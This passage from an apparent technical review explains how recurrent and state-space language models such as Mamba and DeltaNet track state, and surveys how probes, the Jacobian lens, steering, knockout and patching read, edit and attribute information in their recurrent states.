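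The fix is a small change of scale. In Mamba, Grazzi and colleagues replaced each keep factor $s$ with $2s - 1$, and in DeltaNet they doubled $\beta_t$. Both ranges then run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, at no extra computing cost. They trained models on strings of 3 to 40 tokens and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. In the table, 0 is the score for random guessing, 1 is perfect, and each figure is the best of three runs:

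| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Mamba, 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Mamba, −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| DeltaNet, 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| DeltaNet, −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.26 |

The change solved parity completely but did little to improve Mamba's performance on modular arithmetic, where the count returns to zero after a fixed number of steps. A negative keep factor lets the state alternate between two values, which isn't enough to track a cycle of three. Grazzi and colleagues proved that tracking a cycle of three, or of any length that isn't a power of two, requires transition matrices whose products have eigenvalues that aren't real numbers, which real diagonal matrices can't provide.

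### Rotations in Mamba-3

Mamba-3 gets such eigenvalues from a complex-valued state. In practice, the layer groups its state entries into pairs and rotates each pair, like the hand of a clock, by an angle that depends on the token. Rotating by 180 degrees at every 1 solves parity, and rotating by 120 degrees counts the 1s modulo 3.

Lahoti and colleagues tested Mamba-3 on the same three kinds of task. It scored 100% on parity, 98.5% on modular arithmetic without brackets and 87.8% with them. Without the rotations, it scored below 3% on all three. Mamba-2 scored 0.9% on parity and 47.8% on arithmetic without brackets, so it had partly learned the latter. A Gated DeltaNet with the wider range did slightly better than Mamba-3 on both kinds of arithmetic.

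These tests did not include shuffles, and there is reason to expect Mamba-3 to fail to track five shuffled balls. Rotations of the same pair combine by adding their angles, and constant-depth threshold circuits can add a list of numbers. So the reasoning of Merrill and colleagues should also apply to Mamba-3, although its rotations let it solve tasks that Mamba-2 cannot.

### Swaps as reflections

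DeltaNet can go further because its update mixes state entries. When the value to be written is zero, the delta rule multiplies the state by

$$I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged. Take a state of (3, 5) and the key $(1/\sqrt{2}, -1/\sqrt{2})$. With $\beta_t = 2$, the result is (5, 3), so the update has swapped the two entries. With $\beta_t = 1$, the largest value in the original design, the result is (4, 4), which no longer shows which number came first. A strength of 2 reflects the state as in a mirror, and mathematicians call such a matrix a Householder reflection.

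Grazzi and colleagues confirmed this on shuffles of five objects. When each input token either swapped two objects or changed nothing, one layer of DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully. With the original range, even five layers worked only slightly beyond the training length of 32 tokens. Mamba did poorly with either range.

The fix was not enough for harder shuffles. One token can move all five objects, which takes up to four swaps, but DeltaNet makes only one reflection per token. With all 120 shuffles allowed as tokens, no model got whole sequences right even at 30 tokens. Spreading each shuffle over four tokens helped a great deal, and a five-layer DeltaNet with the wider range then did well up to around 200 tokens, or 50 shuffles.

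A layer can make several reflections per token instead of spreading the input over more tokens. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) gives each token $n_h$ keys, values and strengths and applies the delta rule $n_h$ times before moving to the next token. The transition is a product of $n_h$ Householder matrices. Since a shuffle that moves $k$ objects needs at most $k - 1$ swaps, one layer can handle shuffles of up to $n_h + 1$ objects.

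They trained single layers on sequences of up to 128 shuffles and tested them on up to 512. Five objects required four reflections per token, as predicted, and three objects required two. Four objects also needed only two, one fewer than expected. The 24 shuffles of four objects correspond to 24 rotations in three-dimensional space, and any such rotation can be made from two reflections. The trained model used this solution. One of its heads set both strengths to about 2 for every shuffle, and three dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variation in its keys.

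Siems and colleagues also found that adding layers was a poor substitute for adding reflections. They proved that two layers of DeltaNet can track three objects, but two-layer models did badly at this when trained, and five layers weren't enough to learn to track four. When the eigenvalues stayed between 0 and 1, none of the DeltaProduct models learned the task even at the training length. Adding reflections slows the recurrence, whose running time grows in proportion to $n_h$.

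In language models, these changes have had smaller effects. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The wider range made the models slightly worse at predicting text overall but better on code and mathematics. Siems and colleagues found that more reflections per token helped DeltaProduct on texts longer than those in training, and they suggest that it forgets more efficiently. Clearing a head whose keys have 128 coordinates takes 128 updates. DeltaNet makes one update per token, so it needs 128 tokens, while DeltaProduct with three updates per token can do it in about 43.

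### Nonlinear updates and larger states

Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM have no difficulty with shuffles in principle, because they apply a nonlinear function to the state at every step. Their weakness is the reverse of Mamba's: the update rule is strong, but the state is small. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, combined a nonlinear update with the kind of matrix state that linear attention uses:

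$$Z_t = \tanh\left(S_{t-1} W + k_t v_t^\top\right), \qquad S_t = f_t S_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) Z_t$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix, $f_t$ is a forget gate, and tanh maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1. This layer can provably do anything an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network can, including tracking any system with a finite number of states.

Their experiment used three objects instead of five, with 128 shuffles in training and up to 512 in testing. M²RNN's accuracy never fell below 99.5%. A DeltaProduct with a forget gate and two reflections per token was nearly perfect up to 256 shuffles, then got worse. Gated DeltaNet with the wider range never learned the task. Siems and colleagues had reported reliable results on three objects with two reflections, but their version had no forget gate. The gate may explain the difference, since the task requires the layer to preserve its state exactly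 and any decay shrinks it.

Nonlinear updates are slow to train because each step has to wait for the one before it, whereas software can compute many steps of a linear recurrence at once. Mishra and colleagues therefore tried replacing only one recurrent layer in a hybrid model with M²RNN. This gave accuracy gains comparable to using M²RNN for all the recurrent layers, and training was at most 6% slower than for a Gated DeltaNet hybrid. State size still mattered a great deal, as nonlinear networks with small states scored about 20 points below Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet on retrieving information from real documents.

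### Learning to track variables from code

Most of these experiments gave the model the correct order after every shuffle during training, which ordinary text almost never does. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (February 2026) tested whether models could learn the same skill from next-token prediction. They turned shuffles of five objects into Python sessions in which each command rearranges the values of some variables. Every few commands, a print statement shows part of the current arrangement, and the model has to predict the output.

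Three models of 280 million parameters were trained from scratch on 15,000 sessions with up to 64 commands and at most eight commands between reveals, then tested on 128 commands with 16 between reveals. DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task in all five runs, while DeltaNet with the original range and the transformer did not learn it reliably. A pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, could learn single swaps from such sessions when reveals were frequent, but its accuracy dropped as they became sparser. It never learned to follow full shuffles.

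Siems and colleagues then looked for the part of DeltaNet that did the tracking. A head has to use a strength of 2 to swap entries, and only head 3 in layer 12 did so consistently. Its keys also lay in far fewer dimensions than those of any other head. The researchers then gradually reduced the strengths back to the original range in one head of layer 12 at a time. Accuracy fell sharply for head 3 and stayed the same for every other head. This is strong evidence that head 3 was necessary, and it shows where in the model to look for the current arrangement.

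Real programs are harder because the text doesn't always show what happened. A program might swap two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. The model then has to keep a probability for each possible arrangement, which is hard to do with a linear update.

Suppose a system can be in one of three conditions, with probabilities (0, 1/2, 1/2). At each step, a system in condition 2 or 3 has a 50% chance of moving to condition 1, which gives (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The system's output then rules out condition 1. A linear layer can set that entry to zero, but this leaves (0, 1/4, 1/4), which sums to only 1/2. Restoring the probabilities to (0, 1/2, 1/2) requires dividing by their sum, which is nonlinear. If the layer divides only when it reads out the state, the stored numbers halve each round, to 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. In 16-bit half precision, they round to zero after 24 rounds.

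The problem is milder if the state stores a separate probability for each variable in each position. A print statement can then set an entry to 1, so the probabilities stay usable if the program prints every variable regularly. Some sequences of prints still make an entry shrink indefinitely. Siems and colleagues analysed only these two ways of storing the probabilities, so they have not proved that every linear layer must fail. They show that the success on Python sessions depended on the text stating every change exactly.

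### The same order after different shuffles

A state that tracks the present condition correctly doesn't need to keep the steps that led there. Two short shuffles of balls A to E show this:

| Swaps | Start | After the first swap | After the second swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3 | A B C D E | B A C D E | B C A D E |
| Positions 1 and 3, then 1 and 2 | A B C D E | C B A D E | B C A D E |

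A layer can number the balls 1 to 5 and store their current order in five state entries. Both shuffles then end in the same state, (2, 3, 1, 4, 5), apart from rounding. Ball C was in first place at some point during the second shuffle but never during the first. Any answer about this computed from the final state alone must be the same for both shuffles, so a better probe would not help. For the same reason, a model cannot correctly copy both of two different strings that lead to the same state.

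There are ten ways to swap two of five balls, so there are 10 billion possible sequences of ten swaps. These sequences lead to only 60 final orders, so each order can be reached by about 167 million sequences on average. Recording the ten swaps would take about 33 bits, and the record would grow with every further swap, while storing the current order never takes more than 7 bits.

A full language model has many heads and millions of state entries, so it may well keep traces of the swaps elsewhere in its state. A correct answer about the final order is no evidence that it did, which is a problem for anyone auditing how the model reached that answer. By contrast, a transformer's key-value cache keeps entries for every swap in the text, even when the model can't work out the order they produce.

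## What probes recover from the state

Researchers use probes to find out what a state has kept beyond what the model's answers reveal. A probe is a small decoder built to read a particular piece of information from a model's internal numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. The profession probes in *Beyond State Capacity* were linear.

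A successful probe shows that the information is available in the state, but not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this distinction as well established. In the shuffled-balls example, if the state kept a record of every swap, a powerful probe could learn to work out the final order from that record, even if the model could not. The probe's accuracy would then come partly from its own training.

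A failed probe is just as hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't decode. For example, if two state entries are each 1 or −1, their product shows whether they are equal, but no weighted sum of them can separate the equal pairs from the unequal ones. Similarly, the state that Koren and colleagues turned into a table of key-value pairs looked random until they translated it.

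To show that a model uses some information, researchers must change that information in the state and check whether the model's output changes to match.

### Rebuilding a text from the state

Most probes try to recover a single fact from the state, but Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the whole text (*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*). They ran pretrained Mamba-1 models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters on texts of 4 to 256 tokens. A second copy of each model then started from the first copy's final state and tried to reproduce the text. The researchers trained only the second copy, on 282 million tokens, so what the first copy stored depended only on its ordinary training.

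Each attempt's score measured its overlap with the original text, with 100 as a perfect score. The smallest model scored 98.6 on texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 on 128 tokens and 66.6 on 256. Larger models generally did better on long texts, although the 790-million-parameter model beat the largest one at 64 and 256 tokens.

Limited state size can't explain these losses. The smallest model's state has about 590,000 entries, or 2,300 per token for a 256-token text, while Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying layers needed only about 30 per token.

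What the model lost depended heavily on the kind of text. These are the smallest model's scores at 256 tokens:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 69.7 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
| Matching tweets in African American Vernacular English | 59.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6 |
| Random numbers | 0.5 |

Hossain and colleagues also measured how often particular kinds of token went missing from news articles. Numbers were lost most often, with 50.8% missing for the smallest model and 22.7% for the largest. Organization names were lost more often than other names, at 35.8% and 12.3%. When the decoder got a number wrong, it typically got two characters wrong in a token of only two or three. By contrast, Waleffe and colleagues had found that wrong phone numbers usually kept several correct digits, probably because a phone number takes up several tokens and some of them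 can survive.

Rarity is the most likely common factor. In a sample of the training data, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, while each determiner (a word such as "the") occurred about 16,000 times. The model lost determiners less than any other type of word. It also lost more tokens from texts that it predicted less well. This is only a correlation, and the researchers could not check it for dialect because they had no suitable tool for labelling the training data.

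All of these figures depend on the decoder as well as the state. The decoder is itself a language model, so it can fill in a missing "the" from the surrounding words but can seldom infer a missing number. Part of the gap between common and rare tokens may therefore come from the decoder. The score of 0.5 on random numbers is an especially doubtful measure of forgetting, because the decoder was trained on ordinary text, with few long strings of unrelated numbers. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that decoder errors can be mistaken for forgetting, but argue that the method is sound because it reproduces earlier findings.

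The paper contradicts itself on whether Mamba forgets early tokens more than late ones. According to the text, tokens at the beginning go missing up to six times as often as those at the end, but according to the plot's caption, there are more errors at later positions. Besides the recurrent state, the decoder received the convolutional state, which covers the last four tokens, so its near-perfect score on four-token texts shows very little about the recurrent state.

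### How the Jacobian lens works

A decoder derived from the model's own computation has less opportunity to learn the task by itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced one such decoder, the Jacobian lens, for transformers. Wang and Reid extended it to recurrent states in September 2026.

The idea is to measure what a small change inside the model does to its eventual output. Suppose a researcher slightly raises one number in the residual stream at a middle layer. This changes the residual stream at the last layer, both at the current token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of all these effects, with one entry for each pair of an inner number and an output number. In any single prompt it depends on what the model happens to be doing there, so the lens uses the average over many prompts:

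$$J_\ell^{r} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad J_\ell^{h} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$r_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, $h_{\ell,t}$ is that layer's recurrent state flattened into a vector, and $Z$ is the last layer's residual stream summed over the text's tokens. Wang and Reid averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens.

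Multiplying a state by $J_\ell^{h}$ gives a vector in the coordinates of the last layer. The model's output step can then turn this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the state would, on average, push the model towards writing, now or later.

A state entry can affect the output over many tokens because part of it carries over at each step. If a layer reads an entry with a weight of 1 at every token and the keep factor is 0.9, the entry's total effect on the current output and the next two is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The main version of the lens includes these later effects. Wang and Reid also built a version that includes only the effect on the layer's output at the current token, which is 1 in this example.

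The lens's design limits it to naming concepts that are single tokens and to capturing an average effect, which may differ from the effect in a particular text.

### What the lens finds in Mamba

Wang and Reid tested the lens on six sets of prompts, each with known intermediate concepts that the model might form on the way to an answer, such as the intermediate result of a calculation. They looked up how high the lens ranked the concept at its best layer. On their scale, a score of 1 means that the right concept always came first, and 0 means that it never made the top 100. The table gives the results for Mamba-2 2.7B, with a control in which they scrambled the order of the state entries before applying the lens:

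| Prompts | Residual stream | State | Both combined | Scrambled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |

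The state gave higher scores than the residual stream on all six sets. The lens gets 63 chances to find each concept, one per layer, so the scores need a control. Scrambling the entries removed most of the score on every set except poetry, where the score was already low.

The comparison somewhat overstates the state's advantage in arithmetic, because the tuned lens, a decoder with a trained linear map for each layer, reads Mamba-2's residual stream better there than the Jacobian lens does. The tuned lens scored 0.666, still below the state lens's 0.795, and the state lens also beat it on the other five sets. In Mamba-1 and two versions of Mamba-3, reading the state as well as the residual stream improved the scores on at least five of the six sets.

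One example shows what the residual stream can miss. The prompt mentions the US state that contains the Space Needle and asks what it borders to the north. Mamba-2 correctly answers Canada. The prompt never names Seattle, but from the end of "Needle" to the last token, the lens ranks "Seattle" first in the state of layer 28. In the residual stream, "Seattle" is visible at first, then drops out of the top 100 at every layer while the model reads "its northern border", and returns to first place at the end. (The answer strictly depends on Washington, so this doesn't prove that the model reached Canada by way of the city.)

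Other concepts can be read from the residual stream but not from the state. Mamba-2 correctly answered a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, but "May" appeared late in the residual stream and never reached the top 100 in the state.

Wang and Reid also used lists of 80 words to measure how much earlier text they could recover with the lens. At each comma, they counted how many of the words so far were among the lens's top five at any layer, and averaged these counts over the last quarter of the list. The average was 7.5 words for Mamba-1 and 6.7 for Mamba-2, roughly a tenth of the words read. With a second method, which treats the translated state as a sum of up to 25 token directions, they recovered 18.7 words for Mamba-1 and 18.6 for Mamba-2, about a quarter of the words read.

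These counts depend on the method as well as the model. For Mamba-2, the first count rose from 3.1 to 6.7 when the researchers read 63 layers instead of 23. The same count for the transformer Pythia was 2.1, but the lens covers only Pythia's residual stream, not the key-value cache that holds its record of the list.

### Editing the concepts that the lens finds

The lens also assigns each token a direction in the state, meaning a particular combination of entries. Wang and Reid used these directions to replace one concept with another. If $a$ is the direction for the old concept, $b$ the direction for the new one (both of length one) and $x$ the state or residual stream, their edit is

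$$x' = x + |x^\top a|\,(b - a)$$

With $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 1)$ and $x = (3, 1)$, the edit gives (0, 4), moving the old concept's share to the new one. The absolute value matters when the share is negative. For $x = (-3, 1)$, the edit gives (−6, 4), but without the absolute value it would give (0, −2), which pushes the model away from the new concept. Wang and Reid call this edit sign-guarded steering.

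They applied the edit at every token of the prompt, in the middle half of the layers, and ran two tests. In the first, the model had to name a member of a category, such as a country, and the edit succeeded if the new word reached the model's top five predictions. In the second, the model had to use the new concept to answer a question. After an edit from Einstein to Newton, for example, it should give the scientist's first name as "Isaac".

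| Part of Mamba-2 edited | New word in the top five (of 335) | Intended answer to a two-step question (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Residual stream | 291 | 12 |
| State | 258 | 2 |
| Both | 333 | 6 |

In the first test's controls, random edits of the same size to the state never succeeded, and neither did edits in the opposite direction. The state edit even made the new word the most likely prediction in 203 trials. An earlier editing method, which swaps the strengths of the two concepts, worked in 114 trials when applied to both parts and in only one when applied to the state.

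However, naming a concept is a weak test of whether the model reasons with it. The lens directions come from measuring which changes make the model more likely to write a word, so pushing along them should make the model write it. This often happened in the two-step test. All four recurrent and hybrid models that Wang and Reid edited answered "Newton" to the Einstein question, and Mamba-2 gave the new concept in 37 of the 90 trials where both parts had been changed. The two-step test was also hard for Mamba-2 without edits, as it answered only 25 of the original 90 questions correctly.

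The evidence that the state can affect an answer was better for Mamba-3. Editing its state alone produced the intended answer in 16 of 90 trials, compared with one for random edits. Editing the residual stream as well reduced this to zero. In one question, changing an elephant to a snake should have changed the answer to "tongue". The model answered "tongue" after the state edit but "snake" after the combined edit. Wang and Reid don't know why the edits interfere.

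In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied hybrid models whose prompts contained private facts and rules for responding. Probes on a small part of the recurrent state could predict these facts and rules, even after the conversation had moved on to public topics. The researchers then moved the entire state from one conversation into another that followed a different rule, leaving the key-value cache in place. This shifted the model's later decision towards the first conversation's rule. The experiment shows that the model uses its state, but not which entries carry the rule.

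### Tools built for transformers

Many interpretability tools need only a residual stream, so they work on recurrent models with few changes. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three of them on Mamba and RWKV. The tuned lens produced readable predictions from the middle layers, and these improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers.

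In a second test, they fine-tuned Mamba to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They then trained linear probes to identify the right answer on easy questions with Alice. On hard questions with Bob, the probes still distinguished correct from incorrect answers well above chance, generally ranking a true statement above a false one more than 70% of the time. The correct answer was therefore available inside the model even when its output was wrong. But all of these probes read the residual stream, so the result doesn't directly show what the state holds.

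The third tool, steering, did involve the state. The researchers averaged the model's activations over prompts that showed a behaviour and over prompts that showed the opposite, then added the difference during a new run. This worked with both the residual stream and the recurrent state. In one demonstration, they took the difference between the states after "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it to RWKV's state once, just before the response. The model then told a story in French about a dog. The state carried this single change forward, whereas steering the residual stream usually means adding the difference at every token.

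Steering the residual stream and the state together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that changing the residual stream already changes the state, because each layer uses the stream to update its state. Steering had a modest effect on Mamba, changing the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 for a similar transformer.

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked for where Mamba's internal activity limits its performance. In the 130-million-parameter model, they found that layer 20 of 24 stood out on several measures. They selected the parts of that layer whose activity varied most with the selection gate and tested the effect of setting each one to zero. They then multiplied 435 of the more important parts by five and another 155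 by two. They report that this kind of scaling improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks.

The evidence for a narrow bottleneck is weaker than the headline claim. The selection included 668 of the layer's 768 parts. The reported gains also conflict. The paper gives Mamba's largest gain as 17.5%, on an instruction-following test, but an average gain of 23.32%. Another comparison on the same test shows 72.5% accuracy both with and without steering. Mohan and colleagues scaled the layer's activity but didn't decode it. Even if the gains hold up, their method shows that this part of the model affects performance but doesn't show which facts from a text it contains.

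### A state that is readable by design

Designers can choose the update rule so that the entries of the state have a known meaning. *HiPPO* (Gu, Dao and colleagues, 2020) does this for a signal that changes over time, such as a sound wave. The state stores the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the signal's past.

Suppose the state has three entries and covers a fixed stretch of the past, with $x$ running from −1 at the start of this stretch to 1 at the present. The state describes the signal as a weighted sum of the Legendre polynomials $1$, $x$ and $(3x^2 - 1)/2$, and its entries are the coefficients. A signal that rises steadily from 2 to 4 is equal to $3 + x$, so the state is (3, 1, 0). The first entry is the signal's average, the second is its slope, and the third is zero because the signal doesn't curve. Anyone who knows the polynomials can reconstruct the signal from these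 numbers without training a probe. We can also predict that a small state will blur a sudden spike, because a spike needs many more coefficients.

A fixed linear rule keeps the coefficients up to date as the signal continues:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = A s + b f(t)$$

where $f(t)$ is the current value of the signal, $s$ is the state, and the choice of polynomials determines $A$ and $b$. Later state-space models used HiPPO as a starting point for training. In Mamba, training and the token-dependent gates leave the state's contents without any such fixed meaning.

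*HiPPO Zoo* (Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson, 2026) presents five HiPPO variants meant to add the abilities of newer models while keeping the coefficients readable. One handles interactions between past inputs, one covers many timescales at once, and one shows how the goal of forecasting affects what a model remembers. The other two correspond most closely to Mamba.

Salience HiPPO multiplies the whole right-hand side of the update rule by a learned positive number $g(t)$. When $g(t)$ is near zero, the state hardly changes, much as in Mamba when the selection gate is near zero. This is equivalent to slowing time for unimportant inputs and speeding it up for important ones, so researchers can calculate exactly how much weight the state gives each past moment. On selective copying, these weights were high at the tokens the model had to keep and low at the filler.

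Associative Memory HiPPO adds a separate store for key-value pairs. Each key becomes an address between 0 and 1, and the stored values form curves over these addresses. Writing a pair changes the curves mainly near its address. Plotting the curves before and after a write shows the new value and which neighbouring values changed.

Goffinet and colleagues tested the variants on two synthetic tasks and on predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time:

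| Model | Selective copying | Associative recall | Perplexity on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HiPPO with a small network to read it | 27.7% | 20.4% | 6.80 |
| Salience HiPPO | 100.0% | 27.1% | 7.52 |
| Associative Memory HiPPO | 65.7% | 100.0% | 20.41 |
| Mamba | Not reported | Not reported | 5.54 |

Each of the two variants solved the task that matched its design and failed the other. On real text, both did worse than the plain version, and all three did worse than Mamba. Readable coefficients would also be less informative inside a deep language model, because they describe the signal that enters a layer, and above the first layer that signal consists of vectors the model has learned to compute. Someone could reconstruct those vectors from the state but would still have to work out what they mean.

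### How much of the state these methods cover

No one has a complete list of what a trained state contains, so the exact share that the Jacobian lens misses is unknown. In each layer of Mamba-2 2.7B, the lens maps 655,360 state entries linearly to a vector of 2,560 numbers, so it can respond to at most 2,560 independent directions of change. It gives the same reading for any two states that differ only in the remaining directions, which make up at least 99.6% of the total. In practice it may respond to far fewer directions, since Wang and Reid found that the fitted lens had fewer than 16 numerically distinguishable directions at 28 of 63 layers. The share of information it misses may differ from the share of directions, because a state may leave many of its directions unused.

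Averaging probably hides more of what the state stores. A recurrent layer looks up information with a query that depends on the current token, while the lens averages over many tokens and therefore many queries. Suppose a state stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 10 under (0, 1). A query that matches either key returns its value exactly, but the average of the two queries, (0.5, 0.5), returns 7.5. This may be why the lens does well with concepts the model is already using but finds only a fraction of an 80-word list.

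Even a list of 18.6 words carries at most about 290 bits, if each word could be any of 50,000 tokens. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt 128-token passages with a score of 85 from a state with a seventieth as many entries as Mamba-2's. Some of that score came from guessing, and the two models differ, but this rough comparison suggests that a state holds much more of the text than the lens can list. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar limit in transformers, where most of the model's features lie outside the part that the Jacobian lens picks out. *WriteSAE* (2026) instead applies a sparse autoencoder to the recurrent state, which learns to describe activity as a combination of a few features from a large set.

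Wang and Reid also tested whether Mamba-2 needs the readable part of its state. At each token, in 33 layers, they found up to ten lens directions that best described the state and removed them. The model still gave correct answers to all 37 questions it had answered correctly before, so these answers did not depend on the concepts that the lens could read from the state. The model may have had the same information in its residual stream, or in state directions that the lens had not selected.

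## Tracing an answer back to the words it came from

Probes test what a state contains at one moment, but someone investigating a bad answer often wants to know which earlier words caused it. Researchers call tracing an answer back to those words attribution. If a model summarises a contract and gives the wrong deadline, the date may have come from another clause, a note in the margin or the model's training.

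Attention weights are the obvious place to start in a transformer, since each head computes one for every earlier token. A recurrent layer doesn't compute these weights, but we can derive equivalent ones from its update rule.

### A table of weights for Mamba

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived these weights by writing out the recurrence in full. If the state starts at zero, the output at token $t$ is

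$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} C_t \left(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1}\right) B_s x_s$$

where $A$ and $B$ already include the selection gate. Merrill and colleagues used the same sum, without $C_t$, to show that Mamba stays within TC⁰. Here the important point is that each term belongs to one earlier token. Everything in front of $x_s$ acts as that token's weight, which combines the original write, the decay at every later step and the current read.

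Take a state with a single entry, and let every $B$ and $C$ be 1. The layer keeps 50% of the old state at the second token and 80% at the third:

| Token | Input | State after this token | Weight in the final output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 4 |
| Second | 5 | 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Third | 3 | 0.8 × 10 + 3 = 11 | 1 | 3 |

The contributions add up to the output, 11. The third token has the largest weight but contributes the least, so the weights alone are not a reliable measure of contribution. The second output has weights of 0.5 and 1, and the first has a weight of 1. The weights for all the outputs form a triangular table like the one an attention head produces.

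The final state is just the number 11, which isn't enough to recover this table. With the same keep factors, the inputs 0, 10 and 3 also end in 11, but the first token contributes nothing and the second contributes 8. Computing the table requires the values of $A$, $B$, $C$ and $x$ at every token, and serving software normally discards them. An investigator therefore needs either the original text, to run the model again, or a log of those values, which grows with the text. A transformer's cache still holds every key, so the cache and the current query are enough to compute the current row of weights.

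The method also works for the delta rule, with a full matrix in place of each $A$, as in the general form in *LinearKV* (2026). In the earlier example of interference, the delta rule stored 5 under one key and 10 under an overlapping key, and a lookup with the first key returned 9.2. The implied weights are 0.64 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second, so the correct value, 5, contributed 3.2 to the answer and the other value, 10, contributed 6.

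Mamba-1 has one of these tables for every channel in every layer, or 327,680 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Mamba-2 has one per head, or 5,120 in the model of similar size. Ali and colleagues reduced the tables to a single map by averaging over the channels in each layer, adding the residual stream's direct path and multiplying the layers together. They report that the resulting explanations scored about as well as those for transformers of comparable size. But Mamba's weights can be negative, so averaging can hide a token whose weights in two channels have opposite signs.

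### Whether such weights explain anything

Researchers were arguing about attention weights before Mamba existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent text classifiers with an attention layer on top. The weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when they removed the word. For many inputs, they also found very different weights that led to almost the same prediction.

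Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that choosing new attention weights separately for each input, with the rest of the model fixed, allows too much freedom. They instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. When this worked, the new weights guided a simpler classifier less well than the originals did. They concluded that attention can be a useful explanation even when it isn't the only possible one.

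Most of the objection applies to both transformers and Mamba. Above the first layer, the vector at each position already contains information from earlier tokens, so a high weight on "Friday" may reflect something the model read before it. The tables also leave out other steps, which in Mamba include the output gate and the short convolution. Because Mamba has no softmax, deleting one term from its sum leaves the other terms unchanged, whereas removing a token from softmax attention raises the weights of the rest. But the lack of a softmax also means that Mamba's weights don't sum to one and can be negative, so they can't be read as shares of the answer. In both architectures, the weights are best used to identify tokens that may have influenced the answer, which researchers then have to test by changing something inside the model.

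### Cutting the path between two tokens

The most direct test sets some of the weights to zero. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to 672 facts that all the compared models could complete, such as who owns Beats Music. The models had learned these facts in training, so the test traces how the subject's name in the prompt leads to the answer. The researchers cut the path from the subject to the last token in nine consecutive layers at a time and measured how the probability of the right answer changed.

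In Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2, the probability fell markedly when the cut was somewhat past the middle of the model. But GPT-2 depended on the relation words ("is owned by") in its earliest layers, while Mamba depended on them in later ones. GPT-2 also relied heavily on the first token of the prompt, but Mamba did not.

They then cut the path for only some of Mamba's channels. Cutting the slowest-decaying third of the channels had nearly the same effect as cutting all of them, while cutting the fastest-decaying third had almost none. The unrolled sum predicts this, because a fast-decaying channel has lost most of the information about the subject by the time the model answers.

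Cutting a link by zeroing weights puts a model in a condition that never occurs in normal use, so a change in the output doesn't prove that the link carried the answer. When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's link to itself in Mamba-1's final layers, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They have no explanation for the rise.

Patching avoids some of this problem by replacing an activation with one from another real prompt. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, ran Mamba 2.8B on prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and again with the subject changed to Pelé. They then copied one residual-stream vector from the first run into the second and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

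$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{changed}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{changed}}}$$

If "basketball" has a probability of 0.8 in the first run, 0.1 in the second and 0.45 after the patch, the effect is 0.5.

On average over 400 facts, patching worked at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Up to layer 46 of 64, only the subject's position had a strong effect. After that, the effect at the end of the prompt jumped to 1. The output of the recurrence itself mattered mainly at the end of the prompt, much as attention's output does in GPT models. Patching can therefore show roughly where the model retrieves the subject's information from its state.

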